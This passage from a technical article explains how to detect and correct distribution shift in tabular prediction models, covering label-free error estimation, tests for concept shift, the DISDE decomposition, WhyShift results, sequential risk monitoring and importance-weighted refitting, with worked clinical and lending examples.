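An error rate is more useful than an alarm because a team can compare it with a tolerance or convert it into costs. But an estimated error rate can look precise when it has no basis. In the earlier target, 20% of patients come from group C, which the source never contained. If the model is wrong for half of that group, the true error is 26%. Weighting estimates 20% because it can use only groups A and B. If the model is 95% confident about every patient in group C, its average confidence implies an error of 17%.

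A disagreement test is strongest in this situation, since a second model can reverse the predictions for group C and still fit the source rows almost as well. The test would not show whether the error was 17% or 36%, but it would give the team a reason not to trust the other estimates. When overlap is good, weighting or PAPE is the better choice, and a large gap between the resulting estimate and the model's average confidence suggests that the model's calibration has changed.

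Both also depend on the earlier search for pipeline faults. The failed join that skewed the weighting in the streaming example would also skew PAPE's weights, and therefore its estimates.

### What unlabelled rows cannot show

All of these methods use the same information: labelled source rows, target features and a model that predicts from those features. If two situations produce the same information, no method can tell them apart.

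The earlier hospital where group B patients arrive later in their illness is an example. The model's true error rate there is 25%, compared with 20% at a hospital without the delay, but the features have the same distribution at both. Weighting and PAPE therefore estimate 20% for both, apart from sampling error, and a disagreement test is equally likely to raise an alarm at either.

For any set of target features, the true labels could all match the model's predictions or all contradict them, so without further assumptions the error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Białek and colleagues therefore describe estimating it before labels arrive as impossible without some assumption about the shift.

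If p(x) has not changed either, the target rows look exactly like new source rows. Then, for any alarm based on unlabelled rows,

P(alarm | only p(y|x) changed) = P(alarm | nothing changed).

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will therefore detect such a concept shift 5% of the time, regardless of how many rows it receives or how much harm the shift does. The Veterans Affairs risk score came close to this situation, because the outcome rate fell while the mean prediction stayed the same.

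*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* states that covariate shift is the only type of shift that can be identified without labels, but label shift can also change the distribution of the features. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) shows that under suitable assumptions, one can identify even a joint shift in the labels and a few features. Each assumption leads to a different estimate from the same data.

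Suppose the share of the clinic's patients with a raised blood marker goes up from 20% to 35%. If p(y|x) is unchanged (covariate shift), 0.35 × 50% + 0.65 × 12.5% = 26% of patients now have the disease. If p(x|y) is unchanged instead (label shift), 60% do. The risk for patients with a normal marker is 12.5% under covariate shift and 46% under label shift, so among 20 such patients the clinic would expect to find two or three with the disease in the first case and nine in the second.

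## Testing whether the label relationship held

At the clinic where raised blood markers became more common, 20 labels would probably be enough to tell covariate shift from label shift. If the clinic tests 20 randomly chosen patients with a normal marker, the chance of finding the disease in six or more of them is about 3% under covariate shift and 95% under label shift. Most changes in p(y|x) are smaller and take more labels to detect.

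Extra unlabelled rows cannot replace labels when testing whether p(y|x) has changed. Nguyen and colleagues artificially changed p(y|x) while leaving p(x) alone. Accuracy fell sharply, but CALD's ability to detect the altered batches stayed at its baseline. The one visible exception was the forest cover data, where sampling by class had also slightly changed p(x).

### How many labels a test needs

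Under covariate shift, the target labels follow the source relationship for every kind of row. In symbols,

E_T[ (y − p_S(1|x)) g(x) ] = 0

for any function g of the features. If g is 1 for patients in group B and 0 for everyone else, the formula compares group B's observed rate with the rate expected from the source data. A difference too large for chance refutes covariate shift. A difference near zero is weaker evidence, because a rise for some patients in group B can cancel a fall for others.

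In the hospital example where group B patients arrive later in their illness, the model is wrong for 40% of them instead of 30%. For a 90% chance of detecting this 10-point difference at the 5% level, the difference must be at least 3.24 times its standard error. With only 100 source patients from group B, the source error rate alone has a standard error of 4.6 points, so no number of target labels is enough. With 1,000, the team needs about 320 labelled target patients from group B. Half of the target patients belong to that group, so a random sample would need about 640 people.

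The test works only where source and target data overlap. Labels can be used to measure the model's error rate on group C, but the source never contained that group, so there is no source rate to compare it with and no way to tell from these data whether p(y|x) changed. A team that reports a passed test should also report the share of target rows the test covered.

### Checks within feature regions

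In a wide table, the team can divide the rows into regions, for example with a shallow decision tree, and compare the average residual y − f(x) in each region between source and target. A large residual in the target alone does not show concept shift, because the model may make the same error in the source. The additive readmission model, for example, predicts 50.2% for patients with both conditions, whose true risk is 60%, so its residual is almost 10 points in the source too.

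Even a changed residual can be a false alarm if a region pools different kinds of patients. In the earlier example, the observed rate among patients with a score of 30% rose to 42% when the higher-risk of the two groups grew. Weighting the source rows before comparing prevents this false alarm, because the weighted source rate is also 42%. Calibration plots and overall comparisons, such as the one for the Veterans Affairs risk score, lack this adjustment.

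If the team searches many regions for the largest change and then tests that region on the same rows, the change it finds will often be due to chance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, SHIFT, that avoids this by using one part of the data to find a subgroup in which the model's loss has risen and the other part to test it. The user sets the minimum size of the subgroup and of the rise in advance. Small subgroups remain hard to find. In simulations with 8,000 labelled rows from each of the source and target, SHIFT detected a concept shift confined to a subgroup 56% of the time, compared with 26% for the better of two kernel tests.

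### Labels that arrive late or selectively

Labels often arrive in an order that depends on the outcome. Suppose 100 of 1,000 borrowers default within a year, at an even rate. After six months, 50 have defaulted and the outcomes of the other 950 are still unknown. Counting those 950 as having repaid gives a default rate of 5%, so the risk seems to have halved. Leaving them out gives a rate of 100%. A fair test either compares the 50 early defaults with source borrowers' defaults in their first six months, or is run once every loan in the sample is a year old.

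Selective testing by doctors can look like concept shift, just as selective return visits can. Suppose 400 patients have the same recorded features. Half look unwell and have a 30% risk, and the other half have a 10% risk, so the average is 20%. The source hospital tested everyone. The new hospital tests all 200 patients who look unwell but only 50 of the others, and finds 60 + 5 = 65 cases among 250 patients, or 26%. The risk appears to have risen by 6 percentage points, although no patient's risk has changed.

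*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examined this problem in intensive care records from several hospitals. Some of its labels, such as troponin results, existed only if clinicians had ordered the test within a 24-hour window. Correcting only for covariate shift or only for selective labels could misstate the model's performance at a new hospital. Correcting for both gave the least bias at the three shifted hospitals. But in the example above, no column records who looks unwell, so a correction based on the recorded features would fail. Testing a small random sample of patients would give the right answer.

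### Decomposing a drop in performance

Once labels show that performance has dropped, the team can estimate how much of the drop comes from p(x) and how much from p(y|x). Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method for this called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). It compares the source and target relationships on a shared distribution q(x), which favours rows that are common in both:

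q(x) ∝ p_S(x) p_T(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x)).

Write L_S(x) and L_T(x) for the model's average loss on rows with features x, under the source and target label relationships. Then

R_T − R_S = (E_q[L_S] − E_S[L_S]) + E_q[L_T − L_S] + (E_T[L_T] − E_q[L_T]).

The formula goes from source to target in three steps. The first changes the mix of rows from source to shared, the second changes the label relationship while keeping the shared mix, and the third changes the mix from shared to target. The table shows these steps for the hospital with the late arrivals.

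| Stage | Share of group B | Error in group A | Error in group B | Average error | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 10% | 10% | 30% | 12.0% | – |
| Shared mix, source relationship | 20.6% | 10% | 30% | 14.1% | +2.1 |
| Shared mix, target relationship | 20.6% | 10% | 40% | 16.2% | +2.1 |
| Target | 50% | 10% | 40% | 25.0% | +8.8 |

DISDE attributes 2.1 of the 13 points, or 16%, to the changed relationship. A more direct calculation gives 5 points, or 38%, because group B makes up half of the target and its error rose by 10 points. DISDE includes the other 2.9 points in the step from the shared mix to the target, because it computes that step with the target error rates. A small DISDE share for p(y|x) therefore does not prove that the relationship held.

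The shared distribution makes the estimate more precise. If the analyst trains a domain classifier on equal numbers of source and target rows, each source row gets a weight of π(x) and each target row a weight of 1 − π(x), so no weight can exceed 1. In the example, the 1,000 source rows have an effective sample size of 889, compared with 360 under importance weighting.

The decomposition can also help a team choose a remedy. Cai and colleagues recommend considering reweighting if most of the drop comes from the move from source to shared mix, and collecting more rows of the new kinds if most of it comes from the move from shared mix to target. If most of it comes from a changed relationship between features and label, the team may need new target labels or additional features. The method requires a loss that is an average over rows, so it does not work for F1.

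One test of DISDE used census data to train a model to predict employment in West Virginia, then applied it in Maryland. Education, which tends to be higher in Maryland, was deliberately left out. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a change in p(y|x), with a standard error of about 1 point, and 2.1 points to the two changes in the mix of people. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland.

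In another test, a model was trained only on people aged 25 or under and then applied to the general population. The shift from the mix of people shared by both groups to the general population accounted for 17.2 points of the performance drop, while the change in the relationship between features and label accounted for almost none. The second figure is evidence only about people up to 25, because the training data included no older people for comparison.

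### What WhyShift found

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (NeurIPS 2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues applied DISDE to their benchmark, WhyShift. Three of its five datasets come from the US census and are for predicting whether someone earns at least $50,000, lived at the same address a year ago, or has public health insurance. The other two are for predicting whether a traffic accident causes a long delay and whether a taxi ride lasts more than 30 minutes.

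The benchmark covers 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations. The table shows XGBoost's drop in accuracy for seven selected shifts. R² measures how well a configuration's accuracy in the source predicts its accuracy in the target.

| Task | Shift | Drop (points) | Share due to p(y\|x) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Same address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
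| Taxi ride | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident delay | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the age shift by drawing 80% of the source from the younger group and reversing the proportions in the target. The performance drop was slightly larger than the one from California to Puerto Rico, but DISDE attributed none of it to a change in p(y|x). The R² between source and target accuracy was also much higher for the two shifts in which changes in the mix of rows dominated. When p(y|x) changes, accuracy on source data is a poorer guide to which model will do best on the target.

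The study's main figure is unclear. The introduction of the published version describes 169 source-target pairs with drops above 8 points and attributes the drop mainly to concept shift in 80% of them, while a later section gives 87.2%. But the appendix shows that 169 is the total number of pairs examined, and it lists only 14 of the 50 income pairs from California as having a drop of more than 5 points.

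The appendix also defines the 87.2% as the share of pairs with drops above 8 points in which changes in p(y|x) accounted for more than half of the drop. In 70.2% of the pairs with drops that large, they accounted for more than 60%. The result may rest on only 47 pairs, because no whole number out of 169 gives 87.2%, but 41 out of 47 does, and 33 out of 47 gives 70.2%. An August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers 8 datasets and 172 pairs and still finds concept shift to be the most common kind.

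### Variables missing from the table

To find out why the income model failed in Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues fitted one model to Californian rows and another to Puerto Rican rows, both weighted to the shared distribution. They then trained a shallow decision tree to find where the two models' predictions differed most. For XGBoost, the largest differences were among college-educated people who worked at least 35 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

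These jobs often depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish. The income table had no column for language, so Liu and colleagues added English proficiency from the original census records, which reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 to 2.1 points. Adding the same column made no significant difference when they applied the Californian model to South Dakota.

This is good evidence that an omitted variable caused much of the drop, but it does not show that English proficiency itself affects income. The column could be a proxy for schooling, migration history or the local labour market. A proxy is useful for prediction as long as its relationship with the true cause is similar in both places.

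Liu and colleagues also tried adding 250 labelled Puerto Rican rows to the 20,000 Californian rows used for training. For five types of model, accuracy improved more when the 250 rows came from the region they had identified than when they came from Puerto Rico as a whole. However, they needed labels to find that region and had a sample of 4,000 Puerto Rican rows, so a team with only 250 labels could not expect to choose its rows as well.

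An omitted variable can change p(x) and p(y|x) together. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) argues that hidden confounders, which influence both the features and the label, are common in real tables. Suppose a hospital records smoking but not deprivation. Deprived people make up 20% of the source patients, and 60% of them smoke, compared with 20% of other patients. Smokers have a 40% risk of admission if they are deprived and 20% if they are not. Overall, 28% of source patients smoke, and the average risk among those smokers is 29%.

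If deprived people became half of the patients, 40% of patients would smoke and the smokers' average risk would be 35%. A monitor would detect more smokers, which looks like covariate shift, but weighting by smoking would leave the smokers' estimated risk at 29%. Reddy and colleagues show that adding proxies for the hidden variable can improve predictions. The hospital could use the average income of each patient's neighbourhood as a proxy for deprivation.

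### Shifts over time and between hospitals

One objection to WhyShift is that 166 of its 169 pairs compare different places. States and cities differ in wages, laws and insurance rules that the tables leave out, so one would expect concept shift. A hospital or lender that keeps serving the same area might see less of it.

The benchmark's own results partly support this objection. Four of its comparisons over time had drops above 5 points, and all four were mainly covariate shifts. Covariate shift also dominated in some geographic comparisons. For accident models trained in Minnesota, it dominated in 8 of the 11 pairs with drops above 5 points.

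But p(y|x) can also change quickly in one place. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes an American online retailer that predicted which new customers would not buy again within a year. The training data covered customers who joined between January and September 2012. That October, the retailer launched its first "buy one, get two free" promotion. XGBoost's AUROC fell from 0.736 before the promotion to 0.686 for customers who joined afterwards.

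The mix of customers had changed, and the relationship between discounts and customer loss seems to have reversed. Large discounts sent by email were associated with a higher risk of losing the customer before the promotion and a lower risk afterwards. This evidence comes from comparing Shapley values from two models, one trained on each period. The values could also differ because the models were trained on different mixes of customers, so concept shift is likely, but its share of the drop is unknown. Labels took a year to arrive, so when the retailer built the model in September 2013, it had none for customers who had joined since the promotion began.

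Singh and colleagues studied a boosted-tree model that predicts readmission. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% when they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Using SHIFT, they found subgroups harmed by covariate shift and by concept shift. The number of emergency department visits best explained both, and they found that the two hospitals had extracted this feature differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

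If a feature explains both kinds of shift, its definition may have changed. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes a similar problem in a hypothetical sepsis model, where importance weighting fails because the new site measures vital signs differently.

SHIFT's list of explanations needs careful reading when data are scarce, because it includes every feature that the test cannot reject as a sufficient explanation, and a small sample can leave many of them. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, instead search for a small set of features whose relationship with the label has changed, and report that their method needs few target rows.

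The kind of shift may also affect the choice of model. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, compared TabPFN version 2 with XGBoost on nine datasets from WhyShift and TableShift. XGBoost was more accurate under both kinds of shift, but its lead was smaller under covariate shift. The two kinds of shift came from different datasets, so other differences between the datasets could explain the smaller lead. Newer versions of TabPFN have since appeared.

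### Monitoring as labels arrive

Labels usually arrive a few at a time, so repeated tests on them need to control false alarms, just as weekly tests on features do. Podkopaev and Ramdas do this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) with sequential tests, which accumulate evidence that the model's risk has risen by more than a tolerance.

A simple test of this kind updates a score after each label. Suppose the team considers an error rate above 17% harmful and suspects that the rate is now 25%. It starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 0.25/0.17 = 1.47 for each wrong prediction and by 0.75/0.83 = 0.90 for each correct one. If the true error rate is 17% or lower, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the score after every label and raise an alarm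 at 20.

If the true error rate is 25%, the test raises an alarm after about 150 labels. If the rate is 20%, these multipliers shrink the score in the long run, so the test would often miss the harm. Multipliers based on a 20% error rate would detect it after about 980 labels. Practical versions of the test adjust the multipliers as labels arrive.

An alarm from this test means that the model has become less accurate, but it doesn't identify the cause. In the running example, covariate shift alone raises the error rate to 20%. To test the label relationship, the team can keep a separate score for group B, multiplying it by 0.4/0.3 after each error and by 0.6/0.7 after each correct prediction. A larger share of group B patients does not make this score grow on average. If the group's error rate has risen from 30% to 40%, the alarm comes after about 130 labels from the group. This calculation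 treats the source rate of 30% as known, and knowing it accurately enough requires far more than 100 source patients.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also controls false alarms over time. Prediction-powered methods combine a small labelled sample with predictions for the unlabelled rows:

estimated error = average predicted error on all target rows + average (actual − predicted) error on labelled rows.

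Suppose the error rate predicted from the source data is 10% for group A and 30% for group B. Half of the target patients belong to each group, so the predicted rate for the whole target is 20%. By chance, 60% of the labelled patients belong to group B, which raises the predicted rate for the labelled patients to 22%. The model's actual error rate on them is 28%, and adding the 6-point difference to 20% gives an estimate of 26% for the target. If the true rate is 25%, this estimate is closer than the 28% from the labelled patients alone. The 6-point difference is also a sign that p(y|x) has changed, provided the labelled patients are a random sample and the source predictions were accurate for both groups.

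*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a way to monitor a model using only the features of incoming rows. This allows earlier alarms when labels take months to arrive, but like other methods without labels, it cannot detect a change in p(y|x) if the distribution of the features stays the same.

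## Refitting a model with importance weights

A team that has estimated importance weights can also use them to train a new model. Ordinary training looks for the model f with the lowest average loss over the source rows. Weighted training minimises

(1/n) Σ w(x_i) ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

instead. For any fixed f, this is the weighted estimate of the target error from earlier, and it needs the same conditions. Most software for regression and boosted trees accepts a weight for each row, so the refit itself is easy. Whether it lowers the target error depends on the model and the number of rows.

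For large samples, importance weights are best if the model is misspecified, and weighting every row equally is best if the model can express the true relationship. Shimodaira showed this in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*.

### Fitting a line to a curve

Suppose y = x² exactly, x is always 0, 1 or 2, and the developers fit a straight line by least squares.

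| x | y | Source share | Target share | Weight | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 10% | 0.22 | −0.21 | −0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 45% | 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 4 | 10% | 45% | 4.5 | 3.05 | 3.79 |

The unweighted line is −0.21 + 1.63x. At x = 2 it is 0.95 too low, an error that counts less in the source, where 10% of rows have x = 2, than in the target, where 45% do. The line's average squared error in the target is 0.10 × 0.044 + 0.45 × 0.177 + 0.45 × 0.898 = 0.488. The weighted line, −0.95 + 2.37x, is only 0.21 too low at x = 2 and has a target error of 0.189.

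The order of the two errors reverses on the source mix, where the unweighted line has an error of 0.189 and the weighted line has an error of 0.488. A hospital group that still uses the model at its old site should therefore keep the unweighted version there.

Adding an x² term gives a curve that passes through all three points, so its error is zero for any mix of them, without weights. Likewise, weighting only reduces the additive readmission model's error, whereas an extra term for patients with both conditions would eliminate that error, given enough data. When the developers can find the missing term, adding it is the better repair, because they won't have to repeat the repair after the next shift.

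### The cost of weighting a correct model

In their lecture slides, *Lecture 3*, Feng and Tian (2024) explain why a correct model needs no weights. The true parameters minimize the expected log loss at every value of x. Weights change how much each x counts in the average, so the same parameters also minimize any weighted average of that loss over x.

Weights make the fit less precise. Suppose the true relationship in the example is a straight line and the labels have random noise with variance σ². With n source rows, the squared distance between the fitted and true lines, averaged over the target, is about 3.15σ²/n without weights and 4.72σ²/n with them. The team would need about 1,500 rows with weights to match the precision of 1,000 rows without.

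Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended Shimodaira's result in two ways. It now covers finite samples, and it compares the unweighted fit with every possible method instead of only with weighted ones. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters under which the observed labels are most probable, which for a linear model with normal noise means least squares. The theorem bounds the excess risk, the amount by which the fitted model's target loss exceeds that of the true parameters. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, it is no more than

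c × tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) × log(d/δ) / n,

where c is a constant, d is the number of parameters and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The Fisher information matrix I_S measures how precisely the source rows determine the parameters, and I_T measures how much errors in the parameters raise the target loss. For the straight line, the trace is the 3.15 above. Without a shift it would be 2, the number of parameters.

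A second theorem shows that, for any method, there are true parameters for which the expected excess risk is at least tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / (50n). Ordinary maximum likelihood is therefore minimax optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors, meaning that no method can improve on its worst case by more than those factors. The constant factor could easily be larger than the 50% difference in the example, so these two theorems do not show whether the weighted or unweighted fit is better. Ge and colleagues compare the fits with a separate inequality, which shows that when the model is correct, the corresponding trace for the weighted fit is never smaller than the trace for the unweighted fit.

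Importance weighting can lose far more precision than the unweighted fit when a table has many features. For linear regression on d independent normal features with variance 1, the trace is d plus the sum of the squared shifts in the means. If fifty features each shift by 0.3, the trace rises from 50 to 54.5, so the unweighted fit loses about 9% in precision. With importance weighting, the same shifts reduce the effective sample size to 1.1% of the actual sample size.

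The theorems allow arbitrarily large weights, but they assume that the true p(y|x) belongs to the model's family, the log-likelihood is smooth, the loss has a single minimum, and the source rows carry some information about every parameter. The sample must also exceed a threshold, which for logistic regression with 50 features is more than 6 million rows before constants are included, even without a shift. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold may be far from tight.

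When the model is misspecified, the unweighted fit can provably converge to the wrong parameters no matter how many rows it gets, while the weighted fit provably converges to the best parameters for the target. In this case, the guarantee for the weighted fit requires an upper limit on the weights. The proof that weighting is also optimal covers only specially constructed cases.

### Partial weights

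Most models are slightly wrong and most samples are limited, so the best weights often lie between equal weights and full importance weights. A common compromise raises each importance weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where λ = 0 gives equal weights and λ = 1 gives the full importance weights. For groups A and B, λ = 0.5 changes the weights from 0.556 and 5 to 0.75 and 2.24, and raises the effective sample size from 360 to 800.

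Suppose the curve is much flatter than before, y = x + 0.1x², and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the expected squared distance between the fitted line and the true curve over the target, for 500 source rows split exactly 45/45/10.

| Power λ | Error from the wrong shape | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0049 | 0.0063 | 0.0112 |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.0073 | 0.0098 |
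| 1 | 0.0019 | 0.0094 | 0.0113 |

Adding rows reduces the error from noise but not the error from the wrong shape. Of these three powers, 0 is best below about 210 rows, 0.5 from there to about 1,700, and 1 above that.

In practice nobody knows the true curve, so the team has to choose λ from the data. Ordinary cross-validation fits the model to part of the source data, measures its loss on the rest, and repeats this with each part held out in turn. This estimates the source error, so it favours models that suit the source. In the example with y = x², the loss would be 0.189 for the unweighted line and 0.488 for the weighted one, so the team would choose the unweighted line even though the weighted one does better on the target.

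Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed weighting the held-out losses as well. For each held-out part T_j, the score is

(1/|T_j|) Σ w(x) ℓ(f_j(x), y),

where the sum runs over the rows in T_j and f_j is the model fitted to all the other parts. The analyst averages the scores over the parts and chooses the λ with the lowest average. The held-out losses always get their full weights, whatever power the training used. If each part is a single row, the average is an unbiased estimate of the target error of a model trained on n − 1 rows. This is because a held-out row has no influence on the model that predicts it, so the importance-weighting identity applies. The proof works for any loss and any type of model.

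They tested the method by fitting a line to a curve with 150 noisy source rows centred on x = 1 and a target centred on x = 2. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average squared error was 0.356 when they chose λ by ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 when they used the weighted version. Choosing λ using the test labels would have given 0.069, of which 0.0625 is label noise. The test used the true weights, but estimated ones gave similar results.

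This example is very favourable because it has one feature and a badly misspecified model. In a wide table, a few rows may dominate the weighted score, and the choice of λ then depends largely on chance. For clinical records, each patient's visits should also stay together in the same part.

### Averaging instead of choosing

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, avoid picking a single power by fitting a linear model at each of eleven powers from 0 to 1 and averaging the coefficients. They choose how much each fit counts by minimising the sum of two terms. The first is the average squared difference, over the target rows, between the averaged predictions and those of the fully weighted fit, which has little bias but a lot of noise. The second is a penalty that is normally larger the closer the average is to the fully weighted fit. Without the penalty,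 the result would always be the fully weighted fit.

If the model is misspecified, the error of the averaged model approaches that of the best possible average as the sample grows. If the model is correct and the penalty grows with the sample, almost all of the average comes from fits that raise the importance weights to powers near zero. Both results assume that the importance weights have an upper limit and that the analyst can estimate them accurately.

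Another test of the method used American birth records. Models trained on births from 2016 predicted birth weight in 2024 from features such as the mother's age, her smoking and the length of the pregnancy. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same round, averaged over 1,000 rounds, in units of 0.0001 kg².

| Source rows | No weights | Full weights | Power from weighted cross-validation | Averaging |
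|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 111.7 | 142.3 | 110.0 | 103.1 |
| 100 | 26.1 | 34.9 | 23.4 | 21.7 |
| 150 | 11.3 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| 200 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 7.0 | 5.1 |

Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, and averaging did best. But the differences were tiny. With 200 rows, averaging lowered squared error by 0.00037 kg² compared with the unweighted fit, which is about 0.2% for a model that is typically off by 0.4 kg (a squared error of 0.16 kg²). The theory covers only linear models with squared error, not boosted trees.

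### Why flexible models often gain little

Each leaf of a regression tree predicts the weighted average of its training labels, Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i. If all the rows in a leaf have the same weight, the weight cancels out. For example, a leaf that contains only patients from group B predicts the same 30% risk whether each patient has a weight of 1 or 5.

*Clustered random forests with correlated data for optimal estimation and inference* (2025) applies this reasoning to whole forests. As the sample grows, the leaves become so small that the weights are almost constant within each one, so a weighted forest makes the same predictions as an unweighted one. The argument requires independent rows and a smooth relationship between features and label. The paper contrasts this case with correlated data, so the result does not carry over directly to tables of repeated visits.

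In practice, a leaf can mix patients with different risks. Suppose a minimum leaf size forces 100 patients from group A, with a 10% risk, to share a leaf with 100 from group B, with a 30% risk. Without weights, the leaf predicts 20% for everyone. With weights of 0.556 for group A and 5 for group B, it predicts 28%, which is much closer to group B's true risk but further from group A's. If the tree can split the two groups, it predicts 10% and 30% with or without weights.

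Penalties can also make the weights matter. In a common form of boosting with squared error, a leaf's contribution is

Σ w_i r_i / (Σ w_i + λ),

where r_i is the error left by the earlier trees and λ is now a penalty that shrinks small leaves towards zero. With ten rows of weight 1 and a penalty of 10, the tree corrects half of the average remaining error. If each row has a weight of 5, it corrects 83%. That helps if the ten rows reveal a real pattern that is common in the target, and does harm if they are mostly noise. Later trees can correct what remains, so the difference fades unless training stops early.

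Similar reasoning applies to kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth curves with a penalty on complexity. Zhang and colleagues' study of TabPFN cites theoretical work showing that this method can achieve the best possible error rates under covariate shift if the analyst tunes the penalty carefully, while an unadjusted version does not. Weighting the validation losses that determine tree depth or penalties may therefore help a flexible model more than weighting the training rows.

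Importance weights can have little effect on neural networks for a different reason. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but this effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test labels on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

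The logarithmic loss explains most of this. Once a network classifies a row correctly with a large margin m, the weighted loss is about

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256 = 5.5. A network that separates all its training rows can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its outputs, and as the margins grow, a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less. In simple linear cases, the final boundary depends only on where the rows lie. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of how the weights affect training. According to the summary of the theory in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights still have a role when training stops after a limited number of steps, through the margins and the balance between source and target.

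A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) prevents this unlimited scaling, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the weights' effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, also restored part of it, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The strength of the correction then depends on an unrelated setting, which they could offer no principled way to choose. Removing some rows of one class had a lasting effect, unlike weighting.

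Their experiments weighted examples by class, not by covariates, and used images and text instead of tables. Vo and Truong (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, extended the approach to covariate shift, but again with images. A network for readmission data usually stops training long before it fits every label, so weights should have more influence there than they did on the cat and dog images.

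### Tests on real tables

An early test came from drug discovery, where chemists move from one family of compounds to another, so a model trained on old compounds has to predict the properties of new ones. In *Understanding covariate shift in model performance*, McGaughey, Walters and Goldman (2016) used five datasets from a pharmaceutical company. They trained logistic regression on the first 75% of compounds by registration date and predicted the rest, with and without weights from KLIEP. Weighting gave no statistical improvement on any of the five. On a sixth, public dataset, which they divided into two clusters of similar compounds, accuracy was 82.95% (±1.6 points) with weights and 82.73% (±1.2 points) without.

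They checked that the weights varied between compounds, so the correction was active. They also trained classifiers to separate old compounds from new ones and took their high accuracy (90% on the public data) as a sign that the data suited the method. But high accuracy can equally mean that few old compounds resemble the new ones. Weighting may have failed because of this kind of poor overlap, because the many chemical features made logistic regression flexible enough not to need it, or because p(y|x) had changed.

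More recent tests on tabular data are also mostly discouraging. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) predicted students' mathematics scores in a target population and checked the predictions against the real scores. It compared several sets of features for estimating the weights, and tried trimming extreme weights and compressing the features first. The loss of precision from weighting outweighed the reduction in bias, especially for BART, a flexible Bayesian model made of many small trees.

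*Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) predicted voting choices from unrepresentative surveys and found that weighting had mixed results. In one experiment, weighting nearly doubled CatBoost's macro-F1 score from 0.089 to 0.165, which is still poor. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, so rare choices count as much as common ones. The paper suggests that weighting helped CatBoost's flexible boundaries generalise, although the theory implies that flexible models should gain least. Penalties or limits on tree size could explain the gain equally well.

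The choice of model can matter far more than the weights. Zhang and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted XGBoost with unweighted TabPFN version 2 on two small regression datasets. The table shows the mean squared error on the target over ten repetitions.

| Dataset and shift | XGBoost, unweighted | XGBoost, weighted | TabPFN, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerofoil noise, first shift | 11.64 | 11.74 | 3.11 |
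| Aerofoil noise, second shift | 3.57 | 3.60 | 1.65 |
| Concrete strength, first shift | 5.73 | 5.28 | 2.56 |
| Concrete strength, second shift | 7.80 | 6.99 | 4.95 |

Weighting made no real difference on the aerofoil data. On the concrete data, it lowered XGBoost's error by 8% and 10%, but these gains were smaller than the standard errors of the results, which ranged from 0.71 to 1.40. Replacing XGBoost with TabPFN lowered the error by 37% to 73%.

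The experiment could not test whether weights would also have improved TabPFN, because that version does not support weighted fitting. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) has since introduced WeightedPFN, a tabular foundation model designed for weighted data, so such a comparison is now possible.

### From simulated shifts to deployment

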